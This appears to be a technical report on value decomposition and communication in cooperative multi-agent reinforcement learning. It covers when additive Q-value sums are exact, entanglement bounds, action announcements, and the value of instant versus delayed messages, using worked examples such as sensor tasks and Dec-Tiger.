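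Q-learning repeats the fit many times, with targets built from the previous sum, so errors can compound. *Towards Understanding Linear Value Decomposition in Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning* proves that the process can diverge on uniform data. For example, suppose two agents each choose A or B, nothing earns any reward, and the game continues unless both choose B. If the current estimate of the best value is V, the target is γV for the three combinations that continue and 0 for the one that ends the game. The best additive fit assigns 1.25γV to both agents choosing A. At γ = 0.9, the estimate grows by 12.5% in every round, although the true value is 0. If each agent instead chooses A 90% of the time, the fit gives about 1.01γV and the estimate shrinks towards 0. Data from the agents' current policies are therefore safer.

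Some games have none of these problems. Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022) call them decomposable games in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and prove that repeated fitting leads to an optimal Q-function in them.

### A term is not the agent's own return

The fitting condition does not include agent 1's own reward. Suppose that if agent 1 steps out of the corridor in Fetch, it loses one point from its own future deliveries and agent 2 earns five more. If nothing in agent 2's history reveals what agent 1 is about to do, agent 2's term is the same either way. Agent 1's value for stepping aside must then be 4 higher than its value for staying, even though its own return is 1 lower. This helps the team, because an agent that considered only its own deliveries would stay in the way.

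If the agents have seen some of the same things, more than a constant can move between their terms. Suppose both remember M, which is 1 or −1 and adds 4M to the team value. Their terms could include 4M and 0, 2M and 2M, or 10M and −6M, and the sum would be exact in each case. The split doesn't affect the agents' choices, because the amounts that move between terms don't depend on either agent's action. But a term of −6M for agent 2 doesn't show that agent 2 does badly when M is 1.

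### The condition for exactness

The derivation by Sunehag and colleagues split the reward but left each agent's expected return depending on both agents. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out when that dependence disappears. In their model, the policy is fixed, each agent has a finite set of local states, and the team reward is r_1 + r_2, where each part depends only on one agent's local state and action. Each agent's value term is learned from that agent's own rewards and transitions.

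Let z_1 and z_2 now stand for each agent's local state and action, and let P be the joint transition matrix, which gives the probability of every next pair (z_1′, z_2′) from every current pair. Chen and Peng call P *separable* if it is a linear combination of matrices in which the agents move independently:

P = x_1 (A_1 ⊗ B_1) + x_2 (A_2 ⊗ B_2) + … + x_K (A_K ⊗ B_K)

Each A is a transition matrix for agent 1 alone and each B is one for agent 2 alone. The product A ⊗ B multiplies their probabilities, and the weights x add up to 1. Otherwise P is *entangled*, by analogy with quantum physics. Chen and Peng proved that the sum of the local terms is exact for every choice of r_1 and r_2 if and only if P is separable. (If γ is 0, there is no future to split and the sum is always exact.)

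Some of the weights may have to be negative, which makes the definition hard to picture. Equivalently, P is separable when the probabilities of agent 1's next state and action depend only on agent 1's current state and action, and the same is true of agent 2. The agents' moves may still be correlated.

Chen and Peng illustrate this with two drivers. At each step a coin toss activates one of them, who moves, while the other stays put:

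P = ½ (A ⊗ I) + ½ (I ⊗ B)

Here I is the matrix for staying put. If driver 1 moved, driver 2 didn't, so their moves are far from independent. Suppose a driver earns 1 per step in a busy zone and nothing in a quiet zone, and that an active driver always changes zones. Each driver is then equally likely to be in either zone after any step. At γ = 0.9, a driver's own value is 5.5 in the busy zone and 4.5 in the quiet zone. The team value is 11 with both drivers in the busy zone, 10 with one and 9 with none, which in each case is exactly the sum of the drivers' own values.

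The proof that separability is sufficient takes only a few steps. Take any function f of agent 1's state and action, such as its reward, and average it over the next step. Each product in P contributes

x_k × (average of f under A_k, starting from z_1) × (total probability of agent 2's moves under B_k)

The last factor is always 1, so the result is again a function of z_1 alone. The same argument applies to every later step, so agent 1's expected rewards, and therefore their discounted total, depend only on z_1. Agent 2's total likewise depends only on z_2.

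The converse is also intuitive. If agent 1's next state depends on what agent 2 is doing, then for some reward r_1 the value does too, and a term that receives only z_1 cannot represent that dependence. The sum can still happen to be exact for a particular reward, such as a reward of zero.

### How wrong can a nearly separable sum be?

Few real systems are exactly separable. Chen and Peng therefore define a measure E of the distance from P to the nearest separable matrix, based on the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any next event. If R_1 and R_2 are the largest local rewards, then

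| team value − sum | ≤ 4γE(R_1 + R_2) / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, E = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 7.2. The largest possible team value is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. So even if every probability is within one percentage point of a separable system's, the bound allows an error of more than a third of the largest value. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 792, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 200.

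This comes from the square of 1 − γ. The bound covers the worst case, in which the small error in the probabilities pushes the same way at every step and each push reduces future reward as much as possible. Most systems are far from that case. Suppose a dispatcher replaces the coin toss whenever exactly one driver is in the quiet zone, and always moves that driver to the busy zone. When both drivers are in the same zone, the coin toss is still used. A driver in the busy zone then stays there with probability ½ if the other driver is there too, and with certainty if not. Any prediction that ignores the other driver is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, so E is at least 0.25 and the bound is at least 180.

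The actual errors are tiny by comparison. If each driver's term is learned from its own transitions, averaged over how often each situation comes up in the long run, it is 7.69 in the busy zone and 6.92 in the quiet zone:

| Drivers in the busy zone | Team value with the coin | Sum with the coin | Team value with the dispatcher | Sum with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 15.26 | 15.38 |
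| 1 | 10 | 10 | 14.74 | 14.62 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 13.26 | 13.85 |

No sum can match the dispatcher's values exactly, because the first driver in the busy zone adds 1.47 and the second adds only 0.53. But the sum is off by just 0.12 in the situations that keep recurring. The larger error, 0.58, is in a situation that the dispatcher never lets happen again. Chen and Peng describe their bound as a worst case and note that the error can be small even when entanglement is high. A large bound is therefore no evidence that the sum is bad, although a small one does guarantee a small error. They also prove a tighter bound, which measures each agent's dependence on the others separately instead of comparing whole joint matrices.

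Chen and Peng's main application is to *index policies*, which give each agent a priority score based on its own state and activate a fixed number of agents with the highest scores. Each agent's chance of acting then depends on all the others, so the system is entangled, but with many agents the cut-off score hardly changes. Chen and Peng show that the error of the sum grows only as √N, where N is the number of agents. If the team value grows in proportion to N, going from 100 agents to 10,000 multiplies the value by 100 and the error by about 10. In their simulations, the relative error was at most 3%.

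The analysis so far assumes that the reward is a sum of individual rewards, but a cooperative team's shared reward may not be. For such rewards, Chen and Peng add a term e(r)/(1 − γ) to the bound, where e(r) measures how far the reward is from the closest sum. Changing the transitions cannot remove this term. In the lifting game, the closest sum is off by 2, so if the team plays repeatedly with γ = 0.9, the term adds 20 to the bound, while perfect play is worth 100.

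### Terms that VDN can learn and local learning cannot

The "only if" half of the theorem applies to terms that each agent learns from its own reward. VDN fits its terms jointly to the team reward, so their sum can equal the team value exactly even in some entangled systems. Chen and Peng give an example in which agent 1's term has to depend on agent 2's reward.

A simple case of this kind is a pair of drivers who trade zones after every step. Suppose driver 1 earns 3 per step in the busy zone and driver 2 earns 1. Driver 1's next zone is wherever driver 2 is now, so the system is as entangled as it could be, and a term based on driver 1's own zone and reward cannot be right for every starting position. But the team value is still a sum. If driver 1 is in the busy zone now, driver 2 will be there at the next step, then driver 1 again, and so on, so driver 1's zone contributes

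3 + γ × 1 + γ² × 3 + γ³ × 1 + …

Half of these rewards go to driver 2. VDN can put them in driver 1's term because it doesn't track who earns what.

More generally, jointly fitted terms can be exact for every reward that splits if the probability of each agent's next state and action is a function of z_1 plus a function of z_2. Averaging any sum of individual terms over the next step then gives another such sum. The trading drivers meet this condition. The dispatcher's drivers do not, because driver 2's presence can make driver 1 more or less likely to be in the busy zone next, depending on where driver 1 is.

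For a team using VDN, a proof of entanglement is therefore not proof that the sum is wrong.

### What memory changes

Chen and Peng's theorem is about finite local states, not memory. It can still be applied to agents that remember everything if there are finitely many observations and actions and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. There are then finitely many local histories, and each can serve as a local state. The conclusions below follow from applying the theorem this way, and Chen and Peng do not state them.

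An agent's current observation generally doesn't determine the probabilities of its next one, because earlier observations may matter too. Using the agent's full history fixes this problem. The history already contains everything earlier, so the process of local histories is Markov by construction. Separability also requires that agent 2's history not help predict agent 1's next observation once agent 1's history and action are known.

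Memory is sometimes enough to make the sum exact. Suppose agent 1 walks the T-maze, where a green or red light at the start shows which way to turn at the end, while agent 2 stays behind and can still see the light. If the terms use just current observations, only agent 2's term can depend on the colour and only agent 1's on the turn. Going up is worth 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is red, so no sum is exact, and with equal weights the best fit is ½ for every combination of colour and turn. Once agent 1 remembers the colour, its term can equal the team value and agent 2's can be 0.

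Memory can also make an exact sum inexact. Suppose each agent saw one of two coins earlier, and the team earns 1 at the end if the coins match. Without memory, the expected reward is ½ in every situation the agents can distinguish, so a sum can match it. With memory, the team value is 1 or 0 depending on both coins together, and no sum can match it. The best sum still predicts ½, so its predictions of the reward are no worse than before. In general, adding memory can never increase the best sum's expected squared error in predicting the actual return, because the terms need not depend on what the agents remember.

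Memory leaves the coupling between the agents in place, and part of that coupling comes from their influence on each other. In Fetch, whether agent 1 can move forward depends on whether agent 2 is standing in the way, however well agent 1 remembers the last few steps. Memory may help agent 1 guess that the corridor is 90% likely to be clear, but E doesn't fall as long as both cases remain possible, because E is a worst case over joint situations and agent 2's history still determines which case holds. The average error can still fall a lot, which is another reason not to read E as a measure of how well the sum does in practice.

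The rest of the coupling comes from what each agent knows, and it can arise even if agent 2 never affects anything that agent 1 cares about. In the café, let p be the customer's preference and d the barista's drink, each 1 for tea and −1 for coffee. The reward is the product pd. The cashier's history contains p, but the barista chooses d, so no sum of their individual values is exact. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum is 0 for all of them. Remembering past orders doesn't change this, but telling the barista what the cashier knows would.

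## What do messages repair in the sum, and what do they leave unrepaired?

Once the cashier tells the barista the customer's preference p, the barista's term can equal the whole reward pd and the cashier's term can be 0, which makes the sum exact. Messages also make the sum exact in the two-coin example, because if each agent says which coin it saw, either agent's term can equal the whole reward for a match.

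Suppose messages give every agent everything the team has observed and done. With two agents, the sum becomes

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h, a_1) + Q_2(h, a_2)

Both terms now have both histories, so missing observations no longer matter. The only thing each term lacks is the other agent's action.

### A test for interacting actions

Once both terms have the joint history, the earlier test for an exact sum involves only the actions. It requires that

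Q(a_1, a_2) − Q(a_1′, a_2) − Q(a_1, a_2′) + Q(a_1′, a_2′) = 0

for every pair of actions a_1 and a_1′ and every pair a_2 and a_2′. Passing the test is also enough for the sum to be exact. Choose any fixed actions b_1 and b_2, and the test gives Q(a_1, a_2) = Q(a_1, b_2) + [Q(b_1, a_2) − Q(b_1, b_2)], which is a function of a_1 plus a function of a_2. In a larger team, every pair of agents has to pass, whatever the others are doing.

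The lifting game fails this test because 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8, not 0. When each agent has two actions and all entries are weighted equally, the closest sum differs from every entry by a quarter of this number, which is the error of 2 found earlier. The agents observe nothing in this game, so sharing observations can't help.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, studied sums of this form for a single decision-maker who chooses several things at once, such as a combination of drugs. Each term depends on the full state but only one part of the action. In a one-step example, each of two parts gives a reward of 1 on its own, and the two together give 2 + β. The left side of the test is then β, so the sum is exact only if β is 0, but the best fit still picks the best combination whenever β is at least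 −1. At β = −1.5, it picks both parts for a reward of 0.5, when either alone would give 1. Tang and colleagues also point out that a sum has far fewer numbers to learn than a full table, so even a biased sum can be the better choice when data are scarce.

### Three sensors and one bit

The sensor task that Wang and colleagues used to test NDQ contains both problems, a missing observation and an interaction between actions. Three sensors stand in a row, with area 1 between sensors 1 and 2 and area 2 between sensors 2 and 3. The team locates a target only if the sensors on both sides of its area scan that area at the same time. Each scan lowers the team's reward by 5. Target 1 is always in area 1, and locating it adds 20. Target 2 is in area 2 half the time, and locating it adds 30. Each sensor observes only the areas next to it, so sensor 1 can't detect whether target 2 is there.

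When target 2 is present, sensors 2 and 3 should scan area 2 while sensor 1 stays off, which earns 30 − 10 = 20. When it is absent, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1, which earns 20 − 10 = 10. The average is 15 per step. Without a message, sensor 1 has to do the same thing in both cases. If it always scans, the team earns 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. If it always stays off, the team earns 20 or 0, an average of 10. The best average without messages is therefore 12.5, which QMIX reached. If sensor 1 receives a single bit indicating whether target 2 is present, the average rises to 15. With its penalty weight set to 0.001, NDQ learned to send only this message, from sensor 3 to sensor 1.

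The bit supplies the missing observation but leaves the interaction in place. These are the team's rewards when target 2 is present and sensor 3 is scanning:

| | Sensor 2 scans area 1 | Sensor 2 scans area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 scans | 5 | 15 |
| Sensor 1 stays off | −10 | 20 |

The test gives 5 + 10 − 15 + 20 = 20, so no sum matches the table exactly. QMIX's mixing network can't match it either, because it is monotonic and has to rank sensor 1's two actions the same way in both columns. In the table, scanning by sensor 1 gains 15 in one column and loses 5 in the other.

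An inexact sum may still lead to the right actions, depending on the data. The following calculation is not from Wang and colleagues, and it uses a smaller set of actions than their task. Sensors 1 and 3 can scan or stay off, and sensor 2 can scan either area or stay off. Everyone knows the bit, and all three sensors act uniformly at random while the data come in. The best additive fit then gives these values, relative to staying off:

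| Action | Target 2 present | Target 2 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 scans area 1 | −5 + 20/3 ≈ 1.7 | −5 + 20/3 ≈ 1.7 |
| Sensor 2 scans area 1 | −5 + 20/2 = 5 | −5 + 20/2 = 5 |
| Sensor 2 scans area 2 | −5 + 30/2 = 10 | −5 |
| Sensor 3 scans area 2 | −5 + 30/3 = 5 | −5 |

When target 2 is present, sensor 1's scan is wasted and the team earns 15. The team earns 10 when target 2 is absent, so the average is 12.5, the same as without the message. Sensor 1 has the information that target 2 is present, but its term averages over sensor 2's actions in the data, where sensor 2 scanned area 1 a third of the time.

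If sensor 2 scans area 1 with probability q, the value of scanning to sensor 1 is −5 + 20q, which is negative when q is below one quarter. Data from less random behavior would therefore solve the problem. Suppose sensor 2 picks one of its three actions at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its highest-valued action. When target 2 is present, it then scans area 1 with probability ε/3, so sensor 1 switches off when ε is below 0.75, and the team earns its 15.

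This remedy depends on where training starts. In the original task, each sensor can scan in one of four directions or stay off. If one direction covers each area and the sensors choose uniformly among their five actions, scanning area 1 is worth −5 + 20/5 = −1 to both sensor 1 and sensor 2. Sensor 1 is right not to scan when target 2 is present. But when target 2 is absent, neither sensor scans, so the team earns nothing in those steps and averages 10. Reducing exploration makes this worse, because the less each sensor scans, the less the other gains by scanning. QMIX's actual score of 12.5 shows that training on changing data can do better than this, at least with a mixing network.

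Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved that when exploration is low enough, repeated additive fitting has at least one stable solution whose greedy actions are optimal. The five-action example has both such a solution and the bad one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimal actions.

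They also ran an experiment that separates the effect of interactions between agents from the effect of missing information. On nine StarCraft maps, they gave every agent the full state along with its own observation, and trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on stored games from another team's training. QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent more than sums, learned well. VDN did poorly even though its agents had full information.

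### Announcing actions

Agents can also send each other the actions they have chosen. Let agent 1 choose first and announce a_1, so that agent 2's term can depend on it. Then define

Q_1(h, a_1) = max over a_2 of Q(h, a_1, a_2)

Q_2(h, a_1, a_2) = Q(h, a_1, a_2) − Q_1(h, a_1)

The two terms add up to Q for any reward. Agent 1's term is the best value the team can still achieve after a_1, and agent 2's term is the loss from a reply that falls short of the best. In the lifting game, agent 1's values are 10 for lifting and 1 for waiting. Once agent 1 announces that it will lift, agent 2's values are 0 for lifting and −9 for waiting. In the sensor task with target 2 present, sensor 1's values are 15 for scanning and 20 for staying off, so it stays off however the data were collected. More agents make a longer chain, in which each agent's term is the change in the best achievable value caused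 by its own choice.

A similar identity holds with averages instead of maxima. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would earn on average. *SrSv* (2025) writes the team's advantage as

A(h, a) = A_1(h, a_1) + A_2(h, a_2 given a_1) + … + A_n(h, a_n given a_1, …, a_{n−1})

and *AOAD-MAT* (2025) notes that this holds for any order of the agents without further assumptions. In the lifting game with random play, the average reward is 3. If agent 1 lifts, the average rises to 5.5, an advantage of 2.5. If agent 2 then lifts too, the reward is 10, a further advantage of 4.5. The total is 7, which is 10 − 3. If every agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, the team is sure to improve. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) built a transformer on this result that outputs the agents' actions one at a time,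 much as a language model outputs words.

Making the sum exact still simplifies the search for its maximum, but no longer simplifies the function that the agents have to learn. When eight agents with five actions each choose in turn, they compare only 40 options in total. But the last agent's term depends on all eight actions, so it has as many possible inputs as the original team value.

Messages also cause delay, because the agents have to wait for one another. SeqComm, which Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, starts with one round in which agents share encoded observations. It then needs n − 1 further rounds of short messages for n agents to settle the order and announce their actions. Ding, Su and colleagues consider it best suited to tasks that tolerate delay, such as power dispatch, where decisions take minutes, or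 shipping, where they take days.

### Who needs to hear whom?

Many teams can manage with fewer announcements. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the team value is a sum of terms for pairs of agents and that every agent sees the full state. Under their rule, an agent must hear from every earlier agent whose action interacts with its own or with that of an agent yet to choose. The announcements required range from none when no actions interact, which is the case VDN handles exactly, to every agent hearing from all its predecessors when all actions interact.

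The three sensors form a line, since sensors 1 and 3 never scan the same area. If they choose in the order 1, 2, 3, sensor 3 needs to hear only sensor 2. If sensor 3 chooses second, it also has to hear sensor 1, because sensor 2 interacts with both and has not chosen yet. The order therefore affects how many messages the team needs. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so Ding, Tang and Jing use a greedy heuristic.

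Too few announcements can leave a team stuck. In one example, three agents in a line earn 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. Suppose they are all choosing 1. If agent 2 hears agent 1 and agent 3 hears agent 2, agent 1 can move the whole team to 0 by switching. If agent 2 hears both of the others but agent 3 hears nobody, agent 3 won't follow, so agent 1 has no reason to switch.

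These guarantees assume finitely many actions. *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) covers continuous actions in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and gives sufficient conditions for the agents to do as well as a central controller.

### Does announcing help in practice?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ACE*, trained agents that choose in turn, scoring each choice by the best replies still available to the agents after it. In their simplest test, two spiders have to corner a fly that avoids them. The figures are the extra steps each method needed compared with an optimal policy:

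| Grid | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

ACE won every test game on almost all of eight hard StarCraft maps. Because it uses the observations of all units, Li and colleagues also gave QMIX and a version of MAPPO everything that any unit could see. ACE still beat both by a wide margin, so missing observations can't explain its lead. Some of the lead may come from ACE's network design, which treats units and their interactions separately, but ACE stayed well ahead of QMIX on two maps after Li and colleagues removed the part of the network that models how actions affect other units.

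However, the agents may not have needed the announcements once training was over. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary individual values to imitate ACE's choices from local observations alone, and these agents did nearly as well as ACE. This can work because agents that all know h, have learned the same team value and share a rule for breaking ties, as in the XOR game, can each work out the best joint action and play their part without announcements. Announcing actions makes the best joint action easier to find, and it coordinates agents that have no tie-breaking rule or that choose at random.

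The SeqComm experiments are more relevant to missing information, because Ding, Su and colleagues cut each unit's sight range in StarCraft from 9 to 2 and hid its allies from it. SeqComm beat TarMAC, whose agents share encoded observations but not actions, on four StarCraft maps and three particle tasks. Versions of SeqComm with a fixed or random order also beat TarMAC in most tasks, so the gain did not depend entirely on how SeqComm chooses who goes first.

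The results conflict on how much the order matters. The full SeqComm beat both of those versions everywhere, and in a one-step game the team found the best outcome when agent A went first but not when agent B did. *PMAT* (2025) also optimises the order. In ACE, however, shuffling the order made little difference on two StarCraft maps. The conflict may come from how the methods score early choices. ACE assumes the best replies, while agents in SeqComm learn from the replies their successors currently give. In the five-action sensor task with target 2 absent, sensor 1 would value scanning at 10 if it assumed the best reply, but at −1 if the other sensors were still acting at random. Under SeqComm's rule, it therefore matters a great deal whether the agent that goes first depends on a good reply.

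Announcements help less when agents see little. Ding, Tang and Jing tested their announcements on nine traffic signals that had only local data. These signals learned faster than signals that announced nothing, but performed only marginally better. They suggest that the narrow view kept the signals from fully using the announced actions. On a very hard StarCraft map, QMIX improved when agents heard a few of their predecessors, but did worse than plain QMIX when they heard all of them.

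Messages that share observations are easily confused with messages that coordinate actions. In *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), a network combines encodings of every agent's observation and possible actions, and the agents then choose simultaneously. In the main test, six agents each see a private random number, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. The method succeeded 95.7% of the time, while the other methods ranged from 23% to 45%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to dependencies between actions. But an agent that knew all six numbers could check whether its own was among the top two. Even a plain sum would then rank the actions correctly, because the right action averages slightly more than the wrong one when teammates act randomly (one of the 64 joint actions earns 1 and the rest earn −1). The test therefore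 measures the value of sharing observations at least as much as the value of coordinating actions.

### Individual values become harder to interpret

Shared information makes the split between the terms more arbitrary. As in the earlier example with M, any function of what all the agents know can be added to one agent's term and subtracted from another's without changing the sum or any agent's choice. In the sensor task, whenever target 2 is present, sensor 1's term could be 1,000 higher and sensor 2's term 1,000 lower. This shift was impossible before sensor 1 received the bit, because its term could not depend on target 2.

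In a fitted sum, any function of a message can move between the sender's term and the receiver's without changing the total, because the sender knows what it sent. A jump in an agent's value after it receives a message therefore doesn't show that the message was useful. This is a problem for credit measures such as the ΔQ of Amoh and colleagues if the values come from such a sum. Differences between one agent's actions under the same h are safer to interpret, since any such shift cancels.

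When agents announce their actions, even more of the team value can shift between their terms in the sum, and this can affect their choices. Since agent 2 knows both h and a_1, its term could be the entire team value and agent 1's term could be 0. The sum would be exact, but agent 1 would have no basis for choosing its action. An exact sum therefore doesn't ensure that agents find the best joint action when they choose in turn, as it does when they choose separately. ACE avoids this problem by training each earlier agent's value towards the best value that later agents can reach. The version of QMIX that Ding, Tang and Jing tested has no such requirement. Although its mixing network is monotonic, agent 1 can still pick the action with its own highest value and rule out a reply that would have raised agent 2's value by more.

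### Better-informed teammates change the target

The team value is an expected return under given policies. Messages change those policies, so they change the value the sum has to estimate. In the sensor task, the team averages 12.5 per step without the bit and 15 with it. At γ = 0.9, the average return rises from 125 to 150. A sum that was exact before the sensors communicated would then be 25 too low on average.

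The prediction error can even grow as the team improves. Without the bit, the team earns 15 or 10, so a prediction made before target 2 appears or fails to appear has an error variance of 6.25. With the bit, the team earns 20 or 10, and the variance is 25. The earlier rule that more information never increases the average error assumed fixed policies. Comparing value errors before and after adding a channel is therefore a poor way to judge it. A team that passed Chen and Peng's test for an exact sum may also no longer pass after its agents start to communicate, because the test depends on their policies.

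The value target keeps changing during training, and Li and colleagues designed ACE partly to deal with this. ACE calculates each agent's value using the earlier agents' actual choices as input, on the assumption that the later agents will make the best replies. The team then becomes a single learner making a series of choices, so the usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning apply.

Learned messages add another source of error because their meaning can change during training. In the café, the cashier sends wp and the barista multiplies it by v, which is correct when vw = 1. If training raises w from 1 to 1.2 while v stays at 1, the barista's estimate for tea rises to 1.2, even though the customers and drinks haven't changed. Raw observations have a fixed meaning, but they are usually longer, and the receiver has to work out which parts matter.

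## How much is perfect communication worth, and what does delay cost?

A perfect channel gives every agent everything its teammates have observed, immediately and without errors. For a small task with a known model, a planner can calculate the best score a team could reach with such a channel, and no learned message scheme can beat that score. Repeating the calculation with messages that arrive one step late shows how much the delay lowers the best possible score.

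### A team that shares everything

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) model each step as two phases, in which agents first observe and exchange messages and then act. Messages arrive instantly and correctly, and every agent remembers everything it has seen and heard. Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are also free, sending every observation is at least as good as any other communication policy, provided the agents then act optimally.

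A team whose members share every observation can always do at least as well as one whose members send less, or even lie. The proof is an imitation argument. Each fully informed agent can work out which messages the other team would have sent and what its own counterpart would have done in response, so the fully informed team can reproduce the other team's behaviour exactly.

The theorem compares the best possible policies, not the policies that agents learn, so it is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that agents can do worse with all observations than with none.

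A team that shares everything acts like a single agent that sees all the observations and chooses the joint action. This model is called a *multi-agent POMDP*. Its agents need to store only the *joint belief* b, the probability of each state given the joint history, rather than the whole history. At every step, each agent broadcasts its observation, updates b, looks up the best joint action for b and carries out its own part.

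The value of a joint action is the expected reward now plus the expected value of acting well later:

Q_POMDP(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o given b, a) × [ max over a′ of Q_POMDP(b′, a′) ]

Here o is the next joint observation, with one part per agent, and b′ is the belief after it. At the last step, only R(b, a) remains. The maximum is inside the sum, so the team can choose a different joint action for each joint observation.

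### When messages arrive one step late

Waiting for everyone's messages can take too long. Oliehoek and Spaan (2012), in *Tree-Based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication*, give the example of devices that protect an electricity network. The devices exchange sensor readings, but when a cable fails, a device has to react to its own reading at once.

In their model, every agent knows what the whole team had observed and done up to the previous step, and it also has its own newest observation, o_i. It chooses its action by an individual decision rule β_i, which assigns an action to each possible o_i. Write β(o) for the joint action that results when each agent applies its rule to its own part of o. The recursion is then

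Q_BG(b, a) = R(b, a) + max over β of [ Σ_o Pr(o given b, a) × Q_BG(b′, β(o)) ]

BG stands for *Bayesian game*, a game in which each player acts on private information. The maximum is now outside the sum because the team must choose its rules before it knows o. Agent 1 must take the same action whenever it sees the same o_1, whatever agent 2 has seen.

In Dec-Tiger, a player has three actions and hears one of two sounds, which gives 3² = 9 rules per player for choosing an action from the sound, and 81 pairs of rules. A team with instant messages can assign any of the nine joint actions to each of the four pairs of sounds, in 9⁴ = 6,561 ways. A team with delayed messages has only the 81 pairs of rules, but finding the best one is harder because the planner cannot choose the joint action for each pair of sounds separately. Oliehoek and Spaan note that this maximisation is NP-complete, and the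 planner has to repeat it for every belief and joint action it considers.

### Two private bits

In a small example game, two agents each see a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and have to name the other's bit. The team scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

Without messages, agent 1 sees nothing that depends on agent 2's bit, so it is right half the time whatever it does. The team cannot be right more often than agent 1, so its average score is at most 0.5. The agents reach this limit if each guesses that the other's bit matches its own, because both are then right whenever the bits match. If they always guessed 0, they would score only 0.25. With instant messages, they score 1.

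Now let them play ten times, and suppose that they see neither the rewards nor each other's guesses. The cost of a delay depends on whether the bits change:

| Total score over ten steps | No messages | One step late | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bits throughout | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Fresh bits at every step | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Same bits, plus an unseen coin | 2.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Fresh bits, plus an unseen coin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

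If the bits stay the same, a team with late messages loses half a point at the first step and nothing afterwards. If the bits are new each time, a late message describes a bit that no longer matters, so the team does no better than it would without messages.

In the last two rows, the team must also call a fresh coin toss that nobody sees. This halves every score, including the one with instant messages, because neither agent has the result to share. A team that could see the coin would still score 10.

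The assumption that the agents cannot see their rewards matters. If they could, and the bits never changed, they would learn at the first step whether the bits match and would make 9.5 without sending anything.

As in the lifting game, no sum of individual values matches these rewards exactly, even when both agents know both bits. But if all guesses are equally common in the data, the best additive fit gives each agent's correct guess the highest value, so a team using it would still reach the ceiling.

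### Putting a price on missing information

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) put these values in order in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, first published in 2008. For any joint history and joint action,

Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP

Q* is the value when the team follows the best policy without messages. Q_MDP is the value for a team that sees the true state from the next step on:

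Q_MDP(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) × [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ Pr(s′ given s, a) × max over a′ of Q_MDP(s′, a′) ]

A team further to the right in the ordering knows everything that the team to its left knows, so it can always ignore the extra information and do equally well. Each gap is therefore a price in units of reward:

- Q_BG − Q* is what a team without messages would gain from messages that arrive one step late.
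- Q_POMDP − Q_BG is the cost of that one-step delay.
- Q_MDP − Q_POMDP is the cost of not knowing what no agent has observed.

The full value of perfect communication is Q_POMDP − Q*, the sum of the first two gaps. Messages can't close the last gap, which corresponds to the prediction error from what no agent has observed. The gaps are measured in lost reward, so information that would improve the estimates without changing any decision has zero value.

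Planners developed these quantities as upper bounds to speed up the search for the best policy without messages. The search can discard any partial policy whose upper bound is below the value of the best complete policy found so far, so a tighter bound lets it discard more. Oliehoek and Vlassis (2007) introduced Q_BG in *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs* and found it consistently tighter than the alternatives, though it takes longer to compute. In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014), a search with Q_BG solved Dec-Tiger exactly for six steps, where there are about 10⁶⁰ joint policies, while the search with Q_MDP solved it for at most five.

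### The prices in Dec-Tiger

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* gives exact values without messages of −4.00, 5.19, 4.80, 7.03 and 10.38 for two to six steps. A longer game isn't always worth more, because the team must play every step. No exact value is available for 20 steps, but *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) gives a policy worth 29.12.

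The other columns below were calculated for this report from the rules of the game, including two not yet mentioned. If one player opens a door while the other listens, the team gains 9 for the safe door and loses 101 for the tiger's. After any door is opened, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues.

| Steps | No messages | One step late | Instant messages | State visible from the second step |
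|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 10.82 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 8.82 | 13.02 | 38 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 11.02 | 22.70 | 58 |
| 20 | at least 29.12 | about 73 | about 125 | 378 |

In the two-step game, both players listen first. They hear the same thing 74.5% of the time, and the tiger is then on that side with a probability of 97%. If they can compare sounds immediately, they open the other door, which is worth 17.89 on average. Otherwise they listen again. The total is

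−2 + 0.745 × 17.89 + 0.255 × (−2) ≈ 10.82

When messages arrive one step late, each player has only their own sounds to go on when choosing. Opening a door after one sound is too risky because the penalty for opening different doors is 100, so the players listen twice and lose 4. The late messages are worthless because the game ends before anyone can use them.

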